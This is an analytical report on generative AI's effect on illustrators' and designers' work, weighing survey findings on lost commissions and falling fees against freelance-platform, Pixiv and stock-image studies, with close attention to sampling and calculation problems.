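Earlier surveys found much lower use among some groups. *Use of GenAI*, a survey by Queen Mary University of London's Centre for Creative Collaboration, found that only 31% of creative workers had used any form of AI in their work. In a survey by the design magazine It's Nice That, 53% of illustrators had never used AI, although 83% of all respondents had. These surveys reached different people from the 2026 ones, so comparing their results wouldn't give a growth rate.

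Envato's survey comes closer because the company has run it twice. In a year, daily use rose from 49% to 58%, and the share of people actively avoiding AI rose from 3% to 8%. More than a third of AI users now regularly use agentic tools, which carry out multi-step tasks. Some of the change could reflect a different mix of respondents. Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art* put the first sample at over 1,700, so the second was considerably smaller. But daily use and avoidance could also both have risen because people who had been experimenting were making up their minds.

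How much work people do with AI is less certain. Adobe's *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026) says the average creative spends 19 hours a week prompting and generating images and other material. *AI in the Creative Industries* (2025), by the British recruitment firm Major Players, found that only 10% of creative and marketing professionals used AI for more than half of their weekly work, even though 94% of organisations had adopted it. These findings are hard to reconcile, because if that 10% spent 30 hours a week on AI, everyone else would have to average nearly 18 hours to produce Adobe's figure. Better tools and differences between the samples could explain some of the gap, but 19 hours still looks too high for a typical designer.

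Many graphic designers have made AI a regular part of their work within about four years of image generators becoming widely available, though most use it for only some stages of a job. Employers' formal requirements have changed more slowly. By Adobe's count, 85% of American job postings for creative professionals in April 2026 did not explicitly ask for AI skills. Illustrators are more divided, and a substantial group refuses to use AI at all. Adobe's figure of 34% of illustrators using AI daily is more likely to be too high than too low, given whom it excluded.

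Slow adoption is therefore a poor explanation for why AI hasn't replaced more designers. It is also a poor one for illustrators, even if they have been slower to adopt AI, because clients can generate pictures without them.

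## How many illustrators say AI has cost them work, and how has the remaining work changed?

In a survey that the Association of Illustrators published in autumn 2026, 46% of respondents said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British union whose members include illustrators and translators, had put the figure at 26% among illustrators. Such surveys are valuable for a profession of freelancers because they can pick up commissions that never reach a freelance platform or a payroll. They are much less reliable for measuring how many illustrators have lost work, or how much income they have lost.

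### What illustrators reported in 2026

The association's survey received 549 responses. More than half of the illustrators said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous 12 months, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Beijing News (新京报). These falls were not necessarily due to AI. Among people who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over the 12 months, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more.

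A loss of £2,500 equals the fees for about four book jackets at the £600 minimum in London Freelance Branch's rate guide. It is also a fifth of a typical British visual artist's yearly earnings, which CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, put at £12,500. Losses of £10,000 or more were uncommon. About 250 respondents reported losing work to AI, and some of them couldn't say how much, so at most about 60 people, or 11% of the sample, can have reported a loss that large.

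Of the respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure of 46% implies that roughly two fifths of the sample placed themselves in a marginalised group. The gap may exist because these illustrators have fewer long-standing clients, or do more of the low-paid work that clients are quickest to generate for themselves. It may also be that people in these groups who had lost no work were less inclined to respond.

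The association itself warned against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, because a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets were also hurting them. Earnings data support the warning: CREATe found that British visual artists' median earnings had fallen by almost 50% in real terms since its 2010 survey, with illustrators, photographers and fine artists all affected. Image generators were not widely available for most of that period.

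### AI images in the brief

The association said AI was changing how commissions are "structured, valued and carried out", as quoted in The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. The most common change was that clients included AI-generated images in briefs or mood boards, which 62% of those surveyed had experienced.

An illustrator traditionally starts from a written description and perhaps a few reference pictures, then sketches several ideas for the client to choose from. A client who sends a generated picture may already have decided on the composition, the colours and the poses. This can prevent misunderstandings, for example when a publisher struggles to describe the mood of a cover but can show the illustrator something close to it. It can also leave the illustrator with less to invent, and the client may see less reason to pay for the ideas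 stage. The 62% includes people who found the pictures helpful and people who resented them.

Clients had asked 36% of respondents to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, an article on a Brazilian comics site, reported that comics artists had lost opportunities to AI but had also found paid work redrawing or refining its output. He wrote that clients had hired the 36% to copy AI art, while Beijing News reported that clients had asked them to, and an illustrator who was asked could have refused.

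Redrawing AI-generated images can displace an illustrator's work or add to it, depending on what the client would have done otherwise. If a publisher that used to pay £600 for an original book jacket now generates one and pays an illustrator £250 to redraw it, the illustrator loses £350. But if the client is a small brewery that could never afford an original label, the £250 is extra income. Both jobs would fall within the 36%.

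In the association's survey, 31% of respondents also faced pressure to lower their fees, and clients had asked 27% to deliver sooner. Some respondents presumably held out for their usual fee, so the 31% doesn't measure how many were paid less. A shorter deadline can hurt illustrators even at the same fee if it means working through a weekend or turning down another job, but those who can finish sooner have time to take on more work.

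Artists in other countries have similar complaints. About a third of those in the Carnegie Mellon survey said clients or employers expected faster work. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that creative professionals in Japan who had lost income said clients wanted lower fees and shorter deadlines, and often required them to use AI tools. At the start of 2024, only 5% of the British illustrators in the Society of Authors survey had used AI because a publisher or other client asked them to.

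The findings on briefs are probably the most trustworthy in the association's survey, because illustrators see for themselves the generated pictures in the briefs they receive, even if some are hard to recognise. They can't directly observe commissions that never arrived.

### Why the commission never came

Illustrators sometimes learn that they have lost a job to AI. A client may tell them, or a magazine that used to commission a drawing every month may start printing AI-generated ones. More often, enquiries stop, and AI may or may not be the reason. One illustrator told Creative Boom that his Instagram messages, once a steady source of requests for album covers, merchandise and beer labels, had become "a ghost town" over the past year.

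His experience would be hard to record accurately in a survey. If he says AI has cost him work, he may be blaming it for a cut in a brewery's marketing budget. He may also leave out several real losses by answering no, because no client ever told him AI was the reason. These mistakes push the total in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is more common. Heavy press coverage of AI has probably made wrongly blaming it more likely than it was in 2022.

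Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*, which reproduces the Society of Authors' announcement, reports that 26% of the illustrators surveyed said they had lost work to AI and 37% said AI had reduced the value of their income. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% believed AI had reduced their income but did not know of any job they had lost to it. Lower fees would explain this, as would a tendency to blame AI for generally harder times.

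Surveys of working illustrators can also miss the people who were hit hardest, because those who have left the profession are less likely to hear about a survey or feel that it concerns them. Two of the illustrators who spoke to Creative Boom had moved into other jobs, one to full-time design because so little work was coming in and the other to teaching art. Among those still working, experiences vary widely. When an anonymous illustrator asked whether the profession was dying, the replies in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* ranged from people who had never been busier to people thinking of giving up.

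### Losing a job and losing a living

An illustrator who loses one of 20 commissions a year to AI, and may replace it within a week, counts towards the 46% the same as one who has lost every client.

Photographers have reported both lost commissions and higher total income. The Association of Photographers, another British professional body, surveyed its members in January 2025 and again a year later. Both times, 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. But respondents to the second survey also reported a 10% rise in income over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Many of them may have replaced the lost jobs or raised their fees. The rise doesn't rule out displacement, but it suggests that the typical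 respondent's income did not collapse.

It is also hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that members licensed 65% fewer commissioned images. If licences were a photographer's only income, each image would have to earn about three times as much as before (1.10 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 3.1). Photographers do have other income, such as day rates for shoots, but the mismatch may also mean that different members answered in the two years. In that case, neither change describes what happened to any particular group of photographers.

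The survey's figures for money lost need even more caution. The Association of Photographers announced in its press release *Brave New World* (2026) that members' income was "down by 142%", which is impossible because a 100% fall would leave them with no income. The 142% was the increase in losses to AI since the previous survey, as Digital Camera World reported in *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. The average loss in 2026 was £34,900, which implies about £14,400 a year earlier.

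PetaPixel gave the total loss as "£1,012 million", but it converted this to $1.4 million, so the correct figure is about £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average loss of £34,900 gives 29 people. The average seems to come from only about 29 of the roughly 350 respondents who had lost work, and a few photographers who lost large advertising jobs could have raised it considerably. It would be wrong to assume that the other 320 lost a similar amount.

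The figures are lower when surveys measure lost income instead of lost jobs. The Freelance League of Japan found that about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative professionals had earned less over the past year because of generative AI. The Decoder reports that 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% more than half. Someone who lost one commission but quickly found another would not be in either group.

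A second Japanese survey, of about 300 visual creators, put the share at 22%. The newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association conducted it in March and April 2026, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reported that the main reason for lower income was a drop in orders from companies. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 12%. Visual creators may well be losing more than other creative workers.

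| Survey | Replies | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | 787, of whom only some were illustrators | Losing work to generative AI | 26% of illustrators |
| Association of Illustrators, 2025 | 5,000 | Losing work because a client chose AI | 32% |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 | Losing work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Association of Photographers, 2025 and 2026 | About 600 in 2026 | Losing commissioned work to generative AI | 58% both times |
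| Freelance League of Japan | Creative professionals, including illustrators | Lower income in the past year because of AI | About 12% |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association, 2026 | About 300 | Lower income in the past year because of AI | 22% |

The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) described a survey of 1,500 illustrators around the world. Median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and Britain but shrinking for part-timers, and more respondents were supplementing their income with jobs outside illustration. These findings may be connected, because the full-time median can rise when low earners switch to illustrating part-time. For example, if five full-time illustrators earn £15,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, their median is £30,000. If the two lowest earners take other jobs and illustrate part-time, the median for the remaining three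 is £40,000, although none of them has had a pay rise.

### From a few hundred replies to a whole profession

About 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members answered its 2026 survey, and 58% of 600 is 348 people. Nobody knows what happened to the 2,400 who didn't answer, but it is possible to work out the two extremes:

- If none of them had lost work to AI, the share for the whole membership would be 348 ÷ 3,000, or 11.6%.
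- If all of them had, it would be (348 + 2,400) ÷ 3,000, or 91.6%.

Neither extreme is realistic. The lower one is still useful because it holds however strongly self-selection affected the replies, provided the 348 were right about why they lost work. The minimum is higher for working photographers, because the association's members also include students, agents, colleges and businesses. For example, if 2,000 members were working photographers and all the replies came from them, at least 17.4% of those photographers would have lost work.

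The illustrators' survey doesn't allow even this calculation, because nobody knows how many people received it. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators asked readers to share the survey with illustrators, agents, educators, graduates and creative networks across Britain. It said the results would support its campaigning and conversations with government, and it mentioned reduced fees, shorter deadlines and the imitation of artists' styles before people reached the questions. It also said it wanted to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected. Even so, an illustrator who has just lost a regular client has a much stronger reason to spend ten minutes on the survey than one whose year has been normal.

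Most of the questions were also optional, so people with nothing to report could skip them. If many did, the percentages would be too high even for the people who took part.

People tend to leave out these limits when they repeat the results. Ocula, for example, applied the 46% to the whole profession in its headline, *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

The British report *Brave New World?*, published in January 2026, brought earlier survey results to a much wider audience. The Association of Illustrators, the Society of Authors and the Association of Photographers published it with the performers' union Equity and the Independent Society of Musicians. Rachel Drury wrote it, according to *Brave New World* (Vaz, 2026), an MP's account of a parliamentary meeting about the report. The report argues that AI companies should have to get creators' consent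 and pay them for the use of their work, and it warns that Britain "stands on the brink of losing an entire sector".

The report drew on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, including musicians, writers and performers, but it contains little new information about illustrators. The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use* explains that the report compiles surveys the organisations carried out between 2023 and 2025. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* shows that it repeats the Society of Authors' January 2024 figures of 26% and 37%. According to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse*, the report also states that a third of illustrators have lost commissions, which closely matches the 32% from 2025. The report should not count as separate confirmation of either survey.

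Some of the coverage made stronger claims. The Independent's *Urgent warning over GenAI causing a ‘creative jobs crisis’* said that one in three creative jobs was "at risk". A third of illustrators losing at least one commission would not establish that, since most of those illustrators could still be working.

*Brave New World?* is more persuasive on how a client could avoid hiring a particular artist. In one example, the children's illustrator Chris Haughton used Midjourney to generate "a squirrel in the style of Chris Haughton". The cover of his book *A Bit Lost* appeared 88 times in one image dataset. A publisher could do the same instead of commissioning him, though the example doesn't show that any has.

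### How much of the rise since 2024 is real?

The three British figures for illustrators rise from 26% to 32% to 46%, but the first increase is very weak evidence that more illustrators were losing work. The 26% comes from a Society of Authors survey of 787 people, only some of whom were illustrators. If 100 were illustrators, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, more than the 6-point difference between 2024 and 2025. The society's illustrators also probably do more book work than the Association of Illustrators' respondents, who may depend more on advertising or magazines.

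The rise from 32% to 46% is harder to dismiss because the same organisation reported both figures. It is an increase of 14 percentage points, or 44% on the 2025 figure, not 14% as Corrêa de Brito writes. If both surveys had used random samples of 5,000 and 549 people, the margin of error on the difference would be only about 4 points.

But the samples were not random and don't seem closely comparable. The 2025 survey was about nine times larger. Corrêa de Brito describes the association's surveys as tracking employment in the profession, but the 2026 edition was explicitly about AI. A survey with AI in its title is likely to attract a higher proportion of people harmed by AI.

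Self-selection could account for the whole increase. If 320 out of every 1,000 illustrators had lost work to AI in both years, and 18% of those 320 answered the 2026 survey along with 10% of the other 680, there would have been about 58 replies from people who had lost work and 68 from people who hadn't. The 2026 figure would then be 46%, even though the share of illustrators who had lost work hadn't changed. The 2025 survey probably had some self-selection too, so the gap in response rates in 2026 would have to be wider than in this example to explain the rise. That is still plausible for a survey that spread through open invitations.

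A change in the proportion of marginalised respondents, by contrast, could explain only part of the rise. Among respondents outside marginalised groups, the rate in 2026 was 36%, still higher than the 2025 rate for all respondents.

The question, as reported, set no time limit on the loss, so a commission lost in 2023 would still count in 2026. Figures like this tend to rise even when illustrators lose work to AI at a constant rate. If a fifth of those who have never lost a job to AI lose their first one each year, the share who have ever lost one is 20% after one year, 36% after two and 49% after three. The increase between 2024 and 2026 is therefore poor evidence that losses are speeding up.

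The same feature makes it likely that some of the rise is real. Illustrators who had lost work to AI by 2024 would still say so in 2026, unless they had left the profession. The true share could have stayed level only if almost nobody else lost a first commission to AI in more than two years, while image generators improved considerably and many clients began putting generated pictures in their briefs. The share among photographers stayed at 58%, which is some reason for doubt, although different members may have answered each time.

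More illustrators had probably lost at least one commission to AI by autumn 2026 than by the start of 2024. The 20-point increase is too uncertain to estimate how many more, and it doesn't measure how much income they lost.

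## What happened on freelance platforms and image marketplaces?

An illustrator who loses a commission can rarely be sure that AI was the reason. Online marketplaces record jobs and sales, so researchers can look for changes without relying on anyone's explanation for them. On freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients advertise jobs and freelancers bid for them, researchers can compare the number of design jobs before and after image generators arrived. Three groups did so for roughly the same period. Their estimates range from a 17% fall in image work to almost no change, and much of the difference comes from how they counted.

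### Why platforms show changes early

Clients on freelance platforms make a new decision each time they need a picture. A café owner who paid for a menu illustration in June 2022 could try Midjourney for the next one in August without ending a contract or giving notice. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article about research on Upwork, contrasts this with ordinary employment, where contracts change slowly and one job combines many tasks, such as answering emails, attending meetings and dealing with clients. An agency may therefore keep all its designers for years even if AI saves each of them half a day a week.

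Platform work is also remote. Clients already expect to receive a file from someone they will never meet, so a generated file is an easy substitute. Every post or contract has a date, so researchers can look for a change in the month a new tool came out.

A platform's records cover only what happens on that platform. A client who stops posting design jobs may have started generating images with AI, hired an employee, or begun paying a freelancer directly. A difference-in-differences analysis can't always separate these explanations.

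### Three counts of freelance image work

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) analysed 1.39 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. An algorithm formed job categories by grouping the skill tags, such as Photoshop or Excel, that often appeared together in posts. The economists treated two categories, graphic design and 3D modelling, as image work and compared them with data entry, audio services and video services. Image posts fell 17% relative to the comparison group after 20 July 2022, the date they used for the first public release of a major image generator. The fall was still about 13% when they counted only posts from before ChatGPT's release that November, so ChatGPT can't explain most of it.

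Two checks support their result. The image and comparison categories had followed similar trends before July 2022, and the analysis found no effect when it used a made-up release date in January 2022. But many posts never lead to paid work. Demirci and colleagues report that clients chose a freelancer for as few as 25% of posts. If clients would never have filled many of the missing posts, freelancers lost less than 17% of their paid jobs.

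Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers instead of job posts. They compared freelancers offering design, image editing and art with those in other occupations, leaving out writers. They dated the change from April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2; Midjourney followed in July. Relative to the comparison group, image freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. The average freelancer in the sample earned about $230 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss would be about $12.

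The 2.1% figure probably understates the loss. Most freelancers on Upwork get no job in most months, and the mathematical scale that Hui and colleagues used to handle those zeros doesn't translate exactly into percentages. Their estimate that the chance of getting at least one new job in a month fell by 1.4 percentage points is easier to interpret. The average chance across the whole sample was around 24%, so this is a fall of about 6%.

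The size of the earnings loss is less certain than its direction. Without adjusting for each freelancer's past work and ratings, the researchers estimated a loss of 2.2%, which they could not distinguish from zero. When they compared image freelancers with the same freelancers a year earlier, the estimated loss was about three times their main estimate. Their data also covers only profiles still active in April 2023, so it omits freelancers who had quit and closed their accounts by then.

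Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, mainly studied ChatGPT, but they tested image work in an appendix. They sorted 1.6 million jobs from a leading platform, dated September 2021 to August 2023, into narrow submarkets, and compared image-related submarkets with ones whose skills had little to do with what language models can do. Between July and November 2022, the number of image jobs fell by 0.2% relative to the comparison group. After ChatGPT's release, the fall was about 5%. Neither result was statistically significant, and they suggested that image generators might not yet be powerful enough to affect a wide range of freelance jobs.

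| Study | Image work | Comparison group | Period | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling | Data entry, audio and video services | July 2021 to July 2023 | 17% fewer posts |
| Hui and colleagues | Freelancers in design, image editing and art | Freelancers in other occupations, except writing | Monthly results from October 2021 to October 2022 | 2.1% fewer jobs, 5.2% lower earnings |
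| Liu and colleagues | Image-related submarkets | Submarkets with little exposure to language models | September 2021 to August 2023 | 0.2% fewer jobs before ChatGPT and 5% fewer after it, neither statistically significant |

### Why the estimates disagree

Demirci's and Liu's teams may have studied the same platform. Neither named it, but one team found 2,712 different skill tags and the other found 2,719, over almost the same two years. If it was the same platform, the teams disagree about how to measure the same market.

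Demirci and colleagues found a 13% fall from July to November 2022, while Liu and colleagues found a 0.2% fall over the same period, so the choice of months doesn't explain the difference between their results.

Statistical power, a test's ability to detect a real effect, explains some of the disagreement. The margin of error on Liu and colleagues' first estimate runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 8%. On their second, it runs from a fall of 11% to a rise of 1%. The second estimate also counts July to November 2022 as "before", so any work lost in those months would make a later fall harder to see. Hui and colleagues' 2.1% is well inside both ranges, while the 17% is outside both. For the total value of image contracts, Liu and colleagues' margin in the first few months is much wider, from a fall of 34% to a rise of 13%, so their null result is very weak evidence that freelancers'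 incomes held up.

The choice of comparison group affects the estimate more. Demirci and colleagues measured posts in logarithms, so that proportional changes appear as simple differences. After July 2022 the average fell by 0.36 for graphic design, 0.25 for data entry, 0.14 for video services and 0.07 for audio services. The last three are the comparison group, and their average fall was about 0.15, which leaves an effect on graphic design of 0.21, or about 19%. The effect would have been 0.11, or about 10%, if data entry were the only comparison, and 0.29, or about 25%, if audio services were. Demand for video and audio may have held up for reasons unrelated to image generators, such as the popularity of short online videos.

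The way the researchers combined countries and job types matters too. Demirci and colleagues gave each of 61 countries equal weight, so a country with 15 design posts a week counted as much as one with 1,500. Their own summary figures allow a different calculation, for the platform as a whole. Graphic design's share of all posts rose from 22.15% to 24.29%, because other kinds of work, such as writing, were shrinking faster. The combined share of the three comparison categories rose from 12.18% to 13.51%. The relative change in graphic design was therefore

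(24.29 ÷ 22.15) ÷ (13.51 ÷ 12.18) ≈ 0.99

or a fall of about 1%. Both figures can be correct. The larger one describes the average country, and the smaller one describes the total number of posts that freelancers could bid for.

Using logarithms may also account for part of the larger figure. Many small countries had no audio posts in a given week, and since zero has no logarithm, researchers usually add one to every count. That makes falls in small categories look milder than they are. In an invented example, design posts in a country fall from 20 a week to 14, and audio posts fall from one every week to one in seven weeks out of ten. Both fall by 30%, but after adding one to each count, the average logarithm falls by 0.34 for design and 0.21 for audio, so design would appear to have fallen 12% further than audio. Because of this problem, Demirci and colleagues repeated the analysis with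 a method designed for counts, which put the fall in image work at 12% instead of 17%.

Liu and colleagues could have missed a real loss because they gave every submarket equal weight. If designers lost a lot of work to AI in a few large submarkets, such as logos, and none in dozens of small ones, the average would hardly move. Hui and colleagues may also have understated the effect, because they started counting in April 2022, when OpenAI was still limiting access to DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had not yet opened to the public.

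Together, these results suggest that image freelancers on the big platforms lost a small share of their work in the first year, probably well under 17%. A loss of a few per cent would fit the Upwork results and the platform-wide shares, and would fall within Liu and colleagues' margin of error.

### Which freelancers lost work

On Upwork, Hui and colleagues found no sign that a good record protected freelancers. Image freelancers lost more if they had earned more before April 2022, had done jobs requiring more skill or had a higher success rate. Neither a "Top Rated" badge, which about a third of the sample had, nor a higher hourly rate was associated with significantly larger or smaller losses. Brookings describes the losses as especially pronounced among experienced freelancers with higher-priced services, but that fits the study's results for writers better than its results for image work.

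One explanation is that image generators let less skilled freelancers produce work that looks nearly as good, so clients see less reason to pay for a reputation. A simpler one is that successful freelancers had more work to lose, since someone who was getting no jobs before AI arrived can't get fewer. The success rates are from April 2023, so a low rate could partly result from losing work.

Online design contests, in which several designers submit work and the client pays the winner, showed a different pattern. Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023) found that lower-tier designers left a contest site after an automated designer became available there. Liu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people move into other fields when AI threatens their own. The contest and Upwork findings are compatible, because a designer who rarely wins loses little by leaving, while an established freelancer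 may stay and earn less. The Upwork data also left out closed accounts, so it could have missed similar departures.

### More orders at lower prices

AI can also bring in customers. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examined a Chinese platform where people commission art, before and after an advanced image generator was leaked. The average price fell, but orders rose enough to increase total revenue. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders rather than expensive commercial ones, and artists who were already on the platform kept most of the market.

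The average price on a platform can fall without any artist's fee falling. Suppose a platform has 100 commercial orders at £200 each, then gains 100 personal orders at £50, perhaps from people who want a portrait of their game character. The average price drops from £200 to £125, while revenue rises from £20,000 to £25,000. Commercial orders still bring in £20,000, so illustrators who depend on them earn the same in total as before.

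The result is evidence against the idea that image generators always shrink the market for human artists. Whether artists earned more per hour is less clear, because that depends on how long the cheap orders took. A rise in revenue is therefore not enough to justify the paper's advice that creators should "embrace generative AI rather than resist it".

### Losing attention on Pixiv

Many illustrators find clients by posting pictures online, where AI-generated images can compete with theirs even if the people posting them take no commissions. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied this competition on Pixiv, the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Looking at pictures there is free, and artists make money from the site by selling monthly subscriptions to extra work, taking paid requests and advertising their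 books.

On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. The generator could not reliably keep a character looking the same from panel to panel, as comics require, so Kim and colleagues could use comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

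The study covered almost 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 and focused on artists who had been on the site before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of those artists switched to posting mainly AI images. Newcomers posted most of the AI work, and those who used AI averaged about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.56 for established illustrators.

After the launch, established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, or about two pictures a year for the average illustrator. Uploads fell by about 15% among the 1% of illustrators who had posted the most beforehand, but rose by about 7% among the half who had posted the least. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists may have used AI for sketches or details.

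Uploads by commercial illustrators, who linked most of their posts to sites where they sold work, fell 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists. This was larger than the overall fall, but much of the difference came from growth in commercial comics, where uploads rose by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. Only 2.3% of the illustrators were commercial by this definition, so the overall result is mostly about people for whom Pixiv was a hobby or a showcase.

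The effect on attention was much larger. Users bookmark pictures they like, and the number of new bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30% relative to comics. Kim and colleagues could measure this month by month because each bookmark has a date.

They also compared franchises, since most pictures on Pixiv are fan art of series such as Pokémon. For each franchise, they calculated an index by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. If fans posted 1,000 pictures of a series every month before the launch and newcomers then added 300 AI ones a month, the index would be 0.3. On average, a franchise with an index of 0.3 had about 30% fewer bookmarks per picture and about 4% fewer uploads than the trend predicts for one with no AI images. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the link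 with uploads could be (p = 0.075).

The franchise comparison is good evidence that AI images drew attention away from illustrators, since a general decline in Pixiv's popularity would not have followed the spread of AI so closely. The size of the overall fall is less certain. If some users tired of AI pictures and switched to comics, the comparison with comics would add the comic artists' gain to the illustrators' loss. Bookmarks for illustrations and comics had also diverged in August 2022, two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics fair.

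Artists who faced the most competition from AI changed what they did. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags were most popular with AI users cut their use of such tags by about 2 percentage points, from around 20%. Those who drew for the franchises that attracted the most AI images began drawing for a wider range of series. Both are sensible ways to stay visible, though an artist who has built a following for one series may find it hard to start again with another.

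Losing attention affects an artist's income more slowly than losing a client. An illustrator loses a fee immediately when a publisher generates a cover instead of commissioning one. But an artist whose illustration gets 30% fewer bookmarks may lose nothing that month, because existing subscribers keep paying and existing clients keep commissioning work. The loss comes later, because some potential subscribers and clients never discover the artist. It may also be much smaller than 30%, since people who bookmark a picture rarely pay for one. Kim and colleagues did not measure income, so it's not possible to tell from their results how many commissions the missing attention would have produced.

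Losing attention could still look like losing clients. The illustrator who told Creative Boom that his Instagram enquiries had dried up may have had as many potential clients as before, with fewer of them seeing his work. If so, no client chose AI over him, and he may be mistaken about how he lost work.

### Selling next to AI images

Stock-image sites license existing pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists who don't want to commission one. In December 2022 a large site began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them. Because of legal concerns, it still banned AI images from some markets, such as those for pictures containing brand names. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) defined markets by search keyword and compared those that allowed AI images with those that still banned them.

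The number of active sellers rose by 88% and the number of new images by 78%. But the number of people selling non-AI images fell by 23%, and they produced fewer images. Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of non-AI images fell substantially. If the figures for sellers and total sales cover the same markets, sales per active seller fell by about a quarter (1.39 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 0.74). Sellers couldn't respond by charging less, because the site sets one price for all images. It pays them 33% of the net price per licence.

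Buyers had 28% to 35% more variety to choose from, and the estimated quality of new images rose by about 2%. Some of that improvement came from the human sellers who stayed, probably because those with weaker work had left. Prices were fixed, so buyers benefited from better choice rather than cheaper images. They bought many more images overall, so AI images added to sales as well as replacing purchases that buyers would have made anyway.

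In small markets for unusual subjects, production moved almost entirely to AI. Human sellers also lost more ground in pictures without people than in pictures with them. Pictures of recognisable people need those people's legal permission. Goldberg and Lam think this is harder to obtain for generated faces and suggest that the difference helped human sellers stand out. This protects photographers of office workers much more than illustrators who sell backgrounds and patterns.

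The comparison with markets that banned AI images is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after count, but it may exaggerate the losses. If some human sellers shifted their work from markets flooded with AI images to markets that still banned them, the comparison would count those sellers as a loss in one market and a gain in the other, even though they were still working.

The shift in stock sales could also reduce commissions, because a magazine that finds a better stock picture for a niche subject has less reason to hire an illustrator. Goldberg and Lam's data can't show how often this happens, because the site records which pictures people bought but not whether they considered commissioning one.

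### What freelancers said in 2025

The freelance and Pixiv data all end by August 2023, before image generators could accurately render the text on a poster. The stock-image research is about a rule change from 2022, and Goldberg's 2026 talk in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* was still about that change. Interviews are more recent, but they can't replace a count of jobs.

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used AI and seven said it was replacing freelance work. One former graphic designer, who had switched to academic writing, described an unwritten rule in his community that nobody should design a logo for less than five dollars. By 2025, he said, people were charging "one, two, three dollars". He first blamed inexperienced freelancers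 for undercutting others, and then blamed AI and template sites such as Canva.

If the price of a logo falls from $5 to $2, a designer needs two and a half times as many orders to earn as much. Another freelancer told Hasan that a logo which used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. A designer working that fast could earn more per hour at $2 than they used to at $5, but only if they got enough orders, and everyone else competing for those orders on the platform has the same tools.

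Clients can use AI as a bargaining point without using it to do the work. A freelance marketer said that when she asked why a client had offered less for a design, the answer was "I can do this with AI, too." The client still hired a person, so a count of posts or jobs would not show the loss. This makes the older platform studies a poor guide to what has happened to fees.

Hasan's interviews show how prices can fall, but not how often this happens. Only three of the 30 participants described pressure on prices directly, and Hasan found the participants, most of them students, through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They reported growing competition and changes in how they worked, but the study covered writing, virtual assistance, transcription and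 software, so it provides very little evidence about design.

### How far platform results carry over

Most of this evidence is about cheap work. Half the posts on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied had a maximum budget of $168 or less, which is below an experienced British freelance designer's day rate. Small, clearly described jobs are also the easiest for a client to try with an image generator. Liu and colleagues found that, in work exposed to language models, jobs fell by about a quarter in low-budget submarkets and about a sixth in high-budget ones. Image work may follow the same pattern, but they did not test it.

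Expensive commissions may therefore be safer, but on Upwork, image freelancers with higher past earnings lost more than others. Hui and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether highly skilled freelancers on Upwork are also highly skilled compared with the profession generally. An illustrator who gets national advertising campaigns through an agent may rarely compete with Upwork freelancers for clients.

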